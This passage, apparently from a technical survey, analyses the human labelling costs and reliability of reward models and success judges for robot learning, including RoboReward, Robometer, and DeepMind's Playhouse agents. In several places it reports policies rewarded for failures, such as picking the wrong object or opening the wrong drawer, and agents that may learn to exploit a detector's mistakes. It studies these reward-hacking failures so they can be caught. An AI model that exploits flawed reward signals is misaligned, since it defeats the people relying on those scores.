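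The training set has 45,072 scored pairs, each made up of a recording and a command. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of them (16%), whose progress scores came from the people who ran the robots. The other scores came from the generation process or from the assumption that every demonstration deserved a 5.

### How accurate the scores were

The team measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted level and the true one. A model that is always off by one level has an error of 1. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025.

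| Model | Error, all 23 test subsets | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward*, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| *RoboReward*, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The RoboArena column is the better measure of how closely a model matches people, because people assigned its scores and its failures really happened. The first column gives each subset equal weight, so RoboArena makes up only about 4% of that overall figure despite having 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples.

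An ablation on the smaller model shows why the difference between the columns matters. Adding the generated failures to the training data reduced the overall error from 1.450 to 0.845, but the error on RoboArena barely changed (0.797 without them and 0.806 with them). The team concluded that RoboArena's failures are good data but cover only one type of robot, so a general reward model also needs the generated ones. This may be right, but the failures in the other 22 subsets came from the same process as those used in training, so a model can also improve on them by learning how GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 construct a failure. A test on real failures from other robots would distinguish between these explanations.

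### One person per test example

Human annotators reviewed every example in the test set, with one annotator per example. The annotator saw the recording, the command, the proposed score, the scoring rules, and GPT-5 mini's written reasons for accepting the score, and either accepted or rejected the example. The team discarded the rejected examples.

This is faster than scoring from scratch, but an annotator who has read a plausible argument for a score may be less likely to question it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave a score of 5 to a recording in which the robot missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the team prompted the model to describe the video, it produced a plausible but false account in which the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. The team could have tested whether GPT-5 mini's reasons influenced the annotators by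 having a second group score the same examples without seeing those reasons.

Discarding the rejected examples also tends to remove doubtful cases, so the test measures accuracy on recordings where a model and a person already agreed. Nobody checked the generated training labels by hand. The share of examples rejected would have been a useful estimate of their error rate, but the paper's description of the procedure doesn't include it.

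The check may also favour GPT-5 mini, since it helped select the labels it was then tested on. It came second overall but did slightly worse on RoboArena than Qwen3-VL did before any reward training. This possible advantage can't fully explain its high rank, because GPT-5 mini also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena.

### Robots trained on a model's scores

The *RoboReward* team then compared the larger model with a person as the source of reward for a real robot arm. Neither task had appeared in the model's training data. The person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave their usual scores from 1 to 5. Each result comes from 20 trials:

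| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward*, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person was ahead on both tasks, with fifteen successes to the model's ten on the first and eighteen to sixteen on the second, but with only 20 trials these differences could be due to chance. The model's lead over Gemini Robotics-ER on the first task, ten successes to two, is more convincing.

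Judging the attempts did not take a person much work in this experiment. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task and each attempt took at most 70, so the person gave at least 86 verdicts per task. A reward model is more useful when there are many tasks, but that is also when it is hardest to check its scores on each one.

In simulation, the team found that reward models with smaller errors led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83). This supports choosing between reward models by their accuracy on recorded attempts, but it doesn't rule out the problem in *CriticHack*, where a model with good average accuracy rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

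### Comparing recordings without human comparisons

*Robometer*, released in March 2026, addresses a gap in progress labels. Labels based on elapsed time suit successful demonstrations, but there is no obvious number for a frame from a failed attempt. The team avoided the problem by also training its model to identify the better of two recordings, which does not require a number for either. The loss has three parts:

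L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

The first part covers comparisons. The network receives the command and both recordings and outputs a number, z. The loss is −ln σ(z) if the first recording is better and −ln(1 − σ(z)) if the second is, where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. If z = 2, the loss is 0.13 when the first recording is better and 2.13 when the second is.

The second part covers progress in each frame of the first recording:

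L_prog = (1/T) Σ CE(pₜ, p̂ₜ), with pₜ = t/T for a successful demonstration.

Here T is the number of frames, p̂ₜ is the network's predicted probability distribution over ten ranges of progress for frame t, and CE is the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction. With eight frames, the target for the fourth is 0.5. The third part, L_succ, is a binary cross-entropy on whether the task is complete in each frame.

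Nobody compared the recordings by hand. The software forms pairs in three ways:

- It pairs two attempts at the same command and prefers the successful one, or the one with the higher progress score.
- It pairs recordings of different tasks and prefers the one that matches the command. The target for progress in the other recording is 0 throughout.
- It pairs part of a demonstration with a version in which some or all of it runs backwards, and prefers the original.

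DeepMind objected that people find it hard to compare dissimilar episodes. That objection is weaker here, because either existing labels or the way the pair was constructed determines the answer.

*Robometer* tested its model on new recordings from three universities. They showed five types of robot and human hands, and three of these six were absent from the training data. The recordings included deliberate failures and poor attempts, so people had in effect supplied the correct order. The table shows what each ingredient added. The first measure is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful recordings. The second, Kendall's τ, measures how well the final scores rank the attempts. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right.

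| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, but the ordering of attempts improved greatly. If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.31 means 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. A team that measured only how steadily scores rise in successful recordings would have missed the improvement.

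The two *RoboReward* models reached a τ of 0.50 and 0.47 on the same recordings. The *Robometer* method reached 0.55 with the *RoboReward* training data, so both the method and the larger dataset seem to have helped.

The advantage carried over to a real robot arm. After about 45 minutes of practice on a one-stage task, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with rewards from *Robometer*, compared with 55% with rewards from the smaller *RoboReward* model. On a two-stage task, the rates were 70% with *Robometer* and 20% with *RoboReward*. *RoboReward* often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Since that score also ended the attempt, the robot was rewarded for the mistake and couldn't correct it. Luo and colleagues later found a similar weakness in *Robometer* on their drawer task. The experiment with *Robometer* and *RoboReward* compared them only with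 each other, so it doesn't show how much better a person's rewards would have been.

### Where people still took part

People had already done much of the work behind the million recordings. They controlled the robots in the demonstrations, and RoboArena's evaluators scored the attempts they watched. During the robot's practice, someone still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

*Robometer* also had to establish when each task ended. Operators often keep recording after they finish, so the last frame isn't a reliable guide. For each data source, a person watched ten recordings and marked the frame in which the task was complete. *Robometer* then took the point by which 90% of those tasks were finished and applied it to every recording from that source. These points ranged from 70% to 100% of the recording's length. The paper lists 36 sources, so people watched about 360 recordings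 for a dataset of more than a million.

One cut-off per source can't be right for every recording. Where the end of the task varied too much between recordings, the team used the data only for comparisons. One such source had 108,118 recordings, so a person had to make only a few marks to exclude a large set of doubtful labels.

Another source, SOAR, had success labels from a vision-language model. In some recordings, the task was impossible in the scene or already complete in the first frame, and in others the label was wrong. The team used a second vision-language model as a filter, which removed 45% of the recordings. They improved the filter's instructions using a small sample that people had checked by hand.

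### When a judge accepts a failure

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relied even more heavily on a model's judgments. It trained robot policies inside a world model, which predicts the video that a sequence of actions would produce. There was no physical robot or simulator state to check during this training, so Qwen3-VL judged each predicted video five times. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five answers agreed that it was.

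The policy learned by comparing attempts at the same task in groups of eight. Each attempt received an advantage,

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The software discarded any group in which all the attempts had the same verdict, because it contained nothing to compare.

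This rule makes false positives more harmful than false negatives when successes are rare. If all eight attempts fail and the judge rejects them all, the software discards the group and the policy doesn't change. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted failure gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The policy then learns to repeat the failure. If one attempt succeeds and the judge misses it, the software discards the group, so the policy misses a chance to learn but isn't trained to repeat a failure.

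Practice in a world model adds another source of false positives, because the predicted video may be wrong. For example, a cup may appear in the gripper although the fingers never touched it. When Qwen3-VL accepted an attempt, the researchers had the world model predict the outcome of the same actions again with different random noise, and ignored the attempt if the second video showed a failure. When the world model had no data from the test tasks, training raised the policy's average success from 43.4% to 52.3% with this check and to 49.4% without it. The check can't catch an error that Qwen3-VL makes in both videos.

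### Precision and recall on known outcomes

Wang and colleagues also tested two judges on about 10,000 simulated attempts in each of four groups of tasks, with the simulator's record as the correct answer. Precision is the share of the judge's success labels that were correct, and recall is the share of true successes that it found. The results for two of the groups, one that introduces new objects and one that introduces new goals, were very different:

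| Tasks | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| New objects | *Robometer* | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| New goals | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% |
| New goals | *Robometer* | 27.5% | 8.9% |

On the new objects, both judges were about as accurate as the human raters in the Playhouse, though the tasks were simpler. On the new goals, nearly three quarters of the attempts that *Robometer* judged successful were failures, and it missed 91% of the real successes. The goals were new to the policy but not to this judge, since its training data included demonstrations of the same group of tasks.

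These figures measure agreement with a simulator. In the household tasks that Lyu and colleagues studied, simulator checks agreed with people only 69% of the time, so some apparent errors may be faults in the checks. But unreliable checks are unlikely to explain a recall of 8.9%, because the same judge reached 94.8% on another group of tasks from the same benchmark.

Training with *Robometer* as the judge raised success on the new goals from 52.2% to 61.8% in one world model but only to 53.2% in another. The larger gain is surprising for a judge with such low precision. One possible reason is that the predicted videos used in training differed from the simulator recordings used in the accuracy test.

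Wang and colleagues also tested a worse judge, a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per group of tasks. Training policies on its judgments lowered their average success rate from 43.4% to 31.7% with the first world model and to 40.0% with the second.

### People as checkers

Some of these results suggest that, for some tasks, people can leave most of the judging to a model and spend their time testing the finished policy. Wang and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm on four tasks, using Qwen3-VL instead of people to judge its imagined practice attempts. People provided three demonstrations per task and about four hours of unplanned play with the arm. Successes rose from 60 to 86 out of 120 trials.

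The results on the new goals suggest that a pretrained model's errors go unnoticed wherever nobody has checked its judgments. *Robometer* ranked attempts better than its competitors on the new recordings from three universities, but it missed nine in ten successes on a group of simulated tasks, which the earlier results gave no reason to expect. This failure was discovered because a simulator had recorded the true outcomes. A robot in a kitchen has no such record, so a person has to watch at least some of its attempts.

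The second reading is safer for any task on which nobody has yet compared the model with people, but the comparison can be small. Suppose a person reviews 50 attempts that the model accepted. If 45 are real successes, the model's precision on that task is probably between 79% and 96%. If only 31 are, it is probably between 48% and 74%. Fifty verdicts are enough to distinguish a judge that does as well as Qwen3-VL did on the new objects from one that does as badly as it did on the new goals. The person would also have to review some rejected attempts to estimate recall.

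A check made before training can become outdated, because failures too rare to appear among the first 50 attempts may become common as the policy learns. People therefore have to check the agent's behavior again later in training, as with DeepMind's reward model for progress marks.

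## What the labels cost and how the cost grows

Fifty human verdicts per task may be enough to check a pretrained model. Training on human annotations takes far more, from a few thousand descriptions to several million progress marks. The number of labels is a poor guide to the work involved, because a progress mark takes one click, while a recorded instruction and response take two people about a minute. The table therefore also gives the amount of behaviour the labels cover. A dagger (†) indicates a figure calculated from reported ones.

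| Data | Label | Number of labels | Behaviour covered | People per item | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom recordings | Instruction and response | 610,608 episodes | 9,300 hours† | 2 players | 320,144 wordings |
| Playhouse recordings | Instruction and response | 1.2 million† | 25,800 hours† | 2 players | 778,808 wordings |
| Playhouse marks | Progress mark | 5,104,000 | 30,400 hours† | 1.2 raters | Open requests |
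| Tower building, two rounds | Progress mark | 1.7 million† | 10,100 hours† | Not reported | 1 |
| Live test of one agent | Verdict | 7,700† | 183 hours† | 1 setter | Open requests |
| Standardised Test Suite, one agent | Verdict | 1,600 | Not reported | Not reported | 160 scenarios |
| Du and colleagues, household | Verdict | 546,887 recordings, cut into 1,421,111 clips | 2,800 hours† | Majority vote | Movement requests |
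| LOReL, real robot | Description | 6,000 | 150,000 time steps | 2 workers | 1,699 wordings |
| LOReL, simulation | Program's description | 50,000 | 1 million time steps | None | 2,311 wordings |
| Lynch and Sermanet | Description | 10,000 | 3 to 6 hours† | 1 worker | 18 tested |

Among the calculated figures, the tower figure assumes the usual 14 marks per episode, the live-test figure assumes one verdict for each of about 3.5 instructions per episode, and the household figure assumes that each of the 1,421,111 clips lasts seven seconds.

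The Playhouse recordings contain 310,075 five-minute episodes, a total of 2.94 years according to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. Two people took part in each episode, so the recordings required about 5.9 person-years of continuous play, or 29 years of full-time work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

The Playroom episodes average 55 seconds and add up to 1.06 years. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes them as about two years of interaction, which fits only if the team counted both players' time.

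### From hours to money

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports how much human time the Standardised Test Suite saves, but not what raters earned or how long a verdict took. The costs below assume everyone earns 15 dollars an hour, and they double if that wage doubles. They exclude management, software and computing.

| Work | Person-hours | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the Playroom episodes | 18,700 | 280,000 |
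| Recording the Playhouse episodes | 51,700 | 775,000 |
| Watching the marked episodes once per rater, at normal speed | 36,500 | 547,000 |
| Playing the setter in the two tower rounds | 10,100 | 151,000 |
| Testing one agent live | 183 | 2,750 |
| Testing one agent on the Standardised Test Suite | under 31 | under 460 |
| Writing LOReL's 6,000 descriptions, at an assumed 30 seconds each | 50 | 750 |

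Each progress mark in the third row took about 26 seconds of a rater's time and cost about 11 cents. This is a rough estimate that assumes raters watched the recordings at normal speed. They could save time by skipping through a recording, but they also had to stop to place marks. The estimate excludes the time people spent playing in those episodes.

The suite reportedly needs less than a sixth of the 183 hours that a live test takes, so 1,600 recordings would take under 31 hours, or at most 69 seconds each. The team also reports that the suite let it test 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators. That is about 7.3 times as many agents per annotator, a similar gain.

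Most of the saving seems to come from needing fewer verdicts. A live test takes about 86 seconds per instruction, not much longer than the upper estimate for a recorded test, but it covers 7,700 instructions instead of 1,600. The recorded test needed fewer instructions because every agent faced the same scenarios.

Testing can take longer than collecting the training data. By 2022, the team had put over 500 agents through the suite, which took up to 15,300 hours. Testing 500 agents live would have taken 91,700 hours, nearly twice as long as people spent recording the Playhouse episodes. The team reported a 24% increase in its agents' score from the testing and the many changes it guided.

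### How many scores one label supports

Five million labels is a small number for reinforcement learning. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each update to the agent used 96 stretches of practice, each 50 time steps long, and every step needed a reward, for a total of 4,800 rewards per update. If a person had to supply each reward separately, 5,104,000 labels would run out after about 1,060 updates. The cloned agent had trained for about 700,000 updates before its score on the scripted positioning test levelled off.

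Scoring with a reward model takes only computation, so more practice with the same reward model needs no more human time until the agent starts behaving in ways the raters never saw.

Larger networks can also perform better with the same labels. The team trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters and scaled the reward model along with them. Performance rose with every increase in size, and at each size the agent trained on marks beat the one trained only by cloning. The team changed the cloning stage, the reward model and the final agent together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better reward model.

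### How performance grew with more recordings

The 2020 team trained agents on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the Playroom recordings. On the scripted tasks, each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount. Roughly,

score = a + b × log₂(number of episodes),

where b is the gain from one doubling. The gain per doubling is constant, but its price doubles each time. Going from a sixteenth to an eighth of the training recordings takes about 1,050 person-hours of play. Going from half to all takes 8,400, and one more doubling would take another 16,800, or 252,000 dollars at the assumed wage.

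The training method affected b. On instruction-following tasks, the agent that also learned from the discriminator's reward gained more from each doubling of the dataset than the agent trained only by behavioral cloning. A better method therefore makes each new recording more valuable, and its advantage grows with the dataset.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. It also covers only four doublings, and the scores come from scripts that are an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

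In 2021 the team repeated the experiment in the Playhouse and had people judge the agents. More data again led to better agents, and the results varied little across three training runs. Larger networks also did better with people, even though their error in predicting held-out recordings hardly changed. The agents had begun to overfit the language in the recordings, and the team concluded that more data would probably help.

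Both experiments varied the number of recorded demonstrations. The team measured the effect of the marks at only a few points, so there is no comparable curve for them. It is therefore unclear whether the team needed five million marks or could have achieved nearly the same result with one million.

### The cost of a new task

The first tasks take many recordings to teach because the agent has to learn to see, move and understand language. It can reuse those skills in later tasks. The 2020 team tested this by separating out the recordings whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place". An agent trained on only an eighth of these recordings reached 7% of the score it got with the full dataset. With the same eighth plus all the recordings of other tasks, it reached 60%, which was better than training on all the positioning recordings alone.

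Teaching the Playhouse agent a new noun took far less data than its original training. The team added a drum, an object absent from the earlier recordings, and collected new episodes in which people interacted with it. Fewer than 12 hours of these episodes, less than 0.05% of the length of the original recordings, were enough for the agent to reach its final performance at lifting the drum and naming its colour. Teaching it the verb "clear" took about an hour of episodes.

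The two rounds of tower building took 10,100 hours of play for a single type of task. The drum demonstrations took less time partly because they connected a new object with skills the agent already had, whereas the tower marks improved a difficult skill until the agent did better than the average participant. An estimate based on the time needed to teach new words would therefore be far too low for new skills.

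New wordings can cost nothing if the system includes a pretrained language network. Nair and colleagues trained a second version of LOReL in simulation, with a language network that learned only from the program's descriptions:

| Commands | Pretrained network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
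| Reworded by volunteers | 46% | 21% |

Without pretraining, the researchers would have needed descriptions containing the new words, probably many, to get the same benefit. Pretraining on text helps less with a new goal because it provides no examples of what success looks like in the robot's camera images. The success detectors that Du and colleagues tested had the same difficulty with unseen tasks.

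### The cost of a new agent

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a labelled dataset for supervised learning, such as a set of photographs, can be reused in many later experiments. A reward model, however, needs more labels as the agent changes.

In the tower experiment, each point of improvement in the success rate took more than twice as many hours of play in the second round as in the first. The first round took 4,600 hours and raised the rate by 29 points, or about 159 hours per point. The second took 5,500 hours and raised it by 15 points, or about 367 hours per point.

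However, the second agent also had fewer failures left to correct. Round 1 reduced the failure rate from 72% to 43%, removing 40% of the failures. Round 2 reduced it to 28%, removing 35% of the rest. The number of episodes needed to remove 1% of the remaining failures rose much less, from about 1,370 to about 1,890. With only two rounds, nobody can tell which trend would continue.

A correct description of a recording, or a correct verdict on it, stays correct however the agent changes, so LOReL's 6,000 descriptions can train any number of later reward models. But the labelled recordings may become less representative of the agent's current behaviour. Du and colleagues' detectors worked well on new agents doing familiar tasks, so on those tasks an existing detector may need only a check when the agent changes, at least until the new agent learns to exploit the detector's mistakes.

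Evaluation has no such exception, since someone or something has to judge each new agent's attempts. People choose the scenarios for the Standardised Test Suite once, but each evaluation produces 1,600 new recordings. In 2022 the team was already training models to judge attempts at existing scenarios, so that people could spend their time on new ones.

### The cost of another rater

For a set of new episodes, the human time is

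person-hours = N × (k × t + r × v),

where N is the number of episodes, k is the number of people who play in each one, t is its length, r is the number of raters and v is the time each rater takes.

If the recordings already exist, k is zero and a second rater doubles the total hours. If people have to play with the agent first, an extra rater increases the total by a smaller proportion. Suppose one person plays each five-minute episode and each rater takes 69 seconds to rate it. For 121,000 episodes, the total is 12,400 hours with one rater and 17,000 with three, an increase of 37%. If rating takes as long as playing, going from one rater to three doubles the total from 20,200 to 40,300 hours.

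It makes sense to put more effort into rating when the behaviour took a lot of work to collect. It often does with physical robots, because someone has to supervise each attempt and reset the objects. When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to fold a shirt in 2025, each round had 600 attempts. At 69 seconds per verdict, getting a second verdict on every attempt in a round would take 11.5 hours.

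### Matching a simulated partner

LOReL provides the most direct comparison between program and human label budgets, because Nair and colleagues used both kinds of label. The program described 50,000 episodes. People writing one description per episode, at 30 seconds each, would need 417 hours and cost about $6,250. Two descriptions per episode, the number used for the real robot, would cost $12,500, which is still under 2% of the estimated cost of recording the Playhouse data.

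The human descriptions would also be less complete, and some would be unusable. On the real robot, 6,000 descriptions yielded 1,600 usable episodes, so the researchers paid for 3.75 descriptions per usable episode instead of two.

Human feedback takes many hours when the partner has to respond throughout training and judge many goals each time, as IMAGINE's program did at the end of every episode. A person who spent 30 seconds writing one description per episode would need 83 hours for every 10,000 episodes. To supply the negative labels as reliably as the program did, the person would have to consider every known goal. Playground has 256 achievable goals, which is an upper limit because the program never described some of them. At two seconds per goal, checking all 256 would take eight and a half minutes per episode, or 1,420 hours per 10,000 episodes.

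Colas and colleagues found that the partner could be absent from 90% of episodes without a large loss in performance. If this also held for a human partner, the total would fall to 142 hours.

Software could reduce the work further by deriving some labels from others. If a person writes "grasp red door", software needs only a few rules about the vocabulary to infer that the agent also met "grasp any door" and "grasp any red thing". This works in Playground because a small grammar generates every goal. For open-ended requests such as "tidy up a bit", someone would first have to decide which other requests count as met.

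If a program judges success, someone has to write a check for each task type and keep correcting it, so the work depends on the number of task types rather than the number of labels. In the Playhouse, correcting the script for counting questions changed agents' scores by up to 30%.

If a script to check one category of task takes 40 hours to write and correct, and a programmer earns four times as much as a rater, the script costs as much as about 8,300 human verdicts at 69 seconds each. Evaluating one agent on the Standardised Test Suite takes 100 verdicts per category, so the script pays for itself after about 83 agents, if its verdicts are equally good. When it is used to provide reward, it pays for itself almost immediately, because training needs thousands of scores per update. Human raters are cheaper when there are many kinds of request and each needs only a few judgements.

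### Which attempts to label

A verdict teaches little if everyone could have predicted it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* makes this precise with a result from information theory. The information that a verdict carries about the agent's behaviour can't exceed the verdict's entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate and H is in bits. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gives at most 0.01 bits per verdict. At a success rate of 20% the limit is 0.72 bits, at 50% it is 1 bit, and at 89%, the live score of the agent trained on marks, it is 0.50 bits.

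The team therefore needs nearly 90 verdicts on the untrained agent to get as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time. The limit on information per verdict falls again as an agent approaches perfection, so verdicts on ordinary requests become less useful when the team needs to find the last few faults.

Researchers can counter this by labelling attempts whose outcome is uncertain, as DeepMind did with its 162 difficult scenarios. For the original suite, the team recommended including enough scenarios of medium difficulty, because an agent's score can stall when only very hard ones remain. But a success rate on selected scenarios no longer estimates how often the agent satisfies ordinary users, so a team that also wants that estimate needs a random sample as well.

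Progress marks depend less on the overall success rate, because a failed attempt can still earn positive marks and a successful one negative marks.

### Many scenarios or many repeats

The Standardised Test Suite runs each of its 160 scenarios ten times. Whether this is a good use of 1,600 verdicts depends on what the researchers want to know. To estimate an agent's success rate on requests of this kind in general, they need to consider two sources of chance variation:

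variance = B / S + W / (S × n).

Here S is the number of scenarios and n is the number of runs of each. B measures how much the success rate differs between scenarios, and W measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time, B is 0.08 and W is 0.13. These values are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Verdicts | Standard error |
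|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | 2.4 points |
| 160 | 3 | 480 | 2.8 points |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 2.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.1 points |

In this example, 480 verdicts on different scenarios give a more precise estimate than 1,600 verdicts on 160 scenarios. After the first few runs of a scenario, repeating it adds little, because more runs don't show how the agent would handle other requests.

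Repeats are more useful for comparing two agents on the same scenarios, because much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. They also show how consistent an agent is on one request, which *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses to estimate a scenario's difficulty. New scenarios also take time to choose, although a team has to choose each one only once.

The same reasoning applies to training data. A reward model learns more from ten recordings with one description each than from ten descriptions of one recording, unless a single description is often wrong.

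### Getting more from each label

LOReL's workers described every episode twice, including the 1,400 that the researchers later removed. Asking for a second description only when the first reported that the robot had done something could have saved up to 1,400 descriptions, nearly a quarter of the total. But it would have lost some good episodes in which the first worker wrote "do nothing" out of doubt.

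Annotators can also judge one recording against several goals. In the gear experiment by Du and colleagues, judging every recording against all six tasks gave over 610,000 combinations of recording and task. The operators had to perform only one task per recording, and an annotator who had already watched a recording could quickly judge it against the other tasks.

Constructed examples multiply the labels without more human work, but they add no new human judgement. LOReL built about 150 successful examples from each description, which relied on one worker's interpretation of one recording, so a wrong description could make all of them wrong.

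Using models as judges reduces the budget most, because the money then goes mainly to having people check the models' verdicts. At 69 seconds per verdict, reviewing 50 attempts that the model accepted takes just under an hour per task. Reviewing 50 rejected attempts as well doubles that, so checking 100 tasks takes about 190 hours, or 2,900 dollars. Running this check at three stages of training would cost about 8,600 dollars, compared with an estimated 547,000 for the progress marks.

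The two amounts pay for different things. The checks only show which tasks the model is unreliable on, and people still have to supply the training labels for those tasks.
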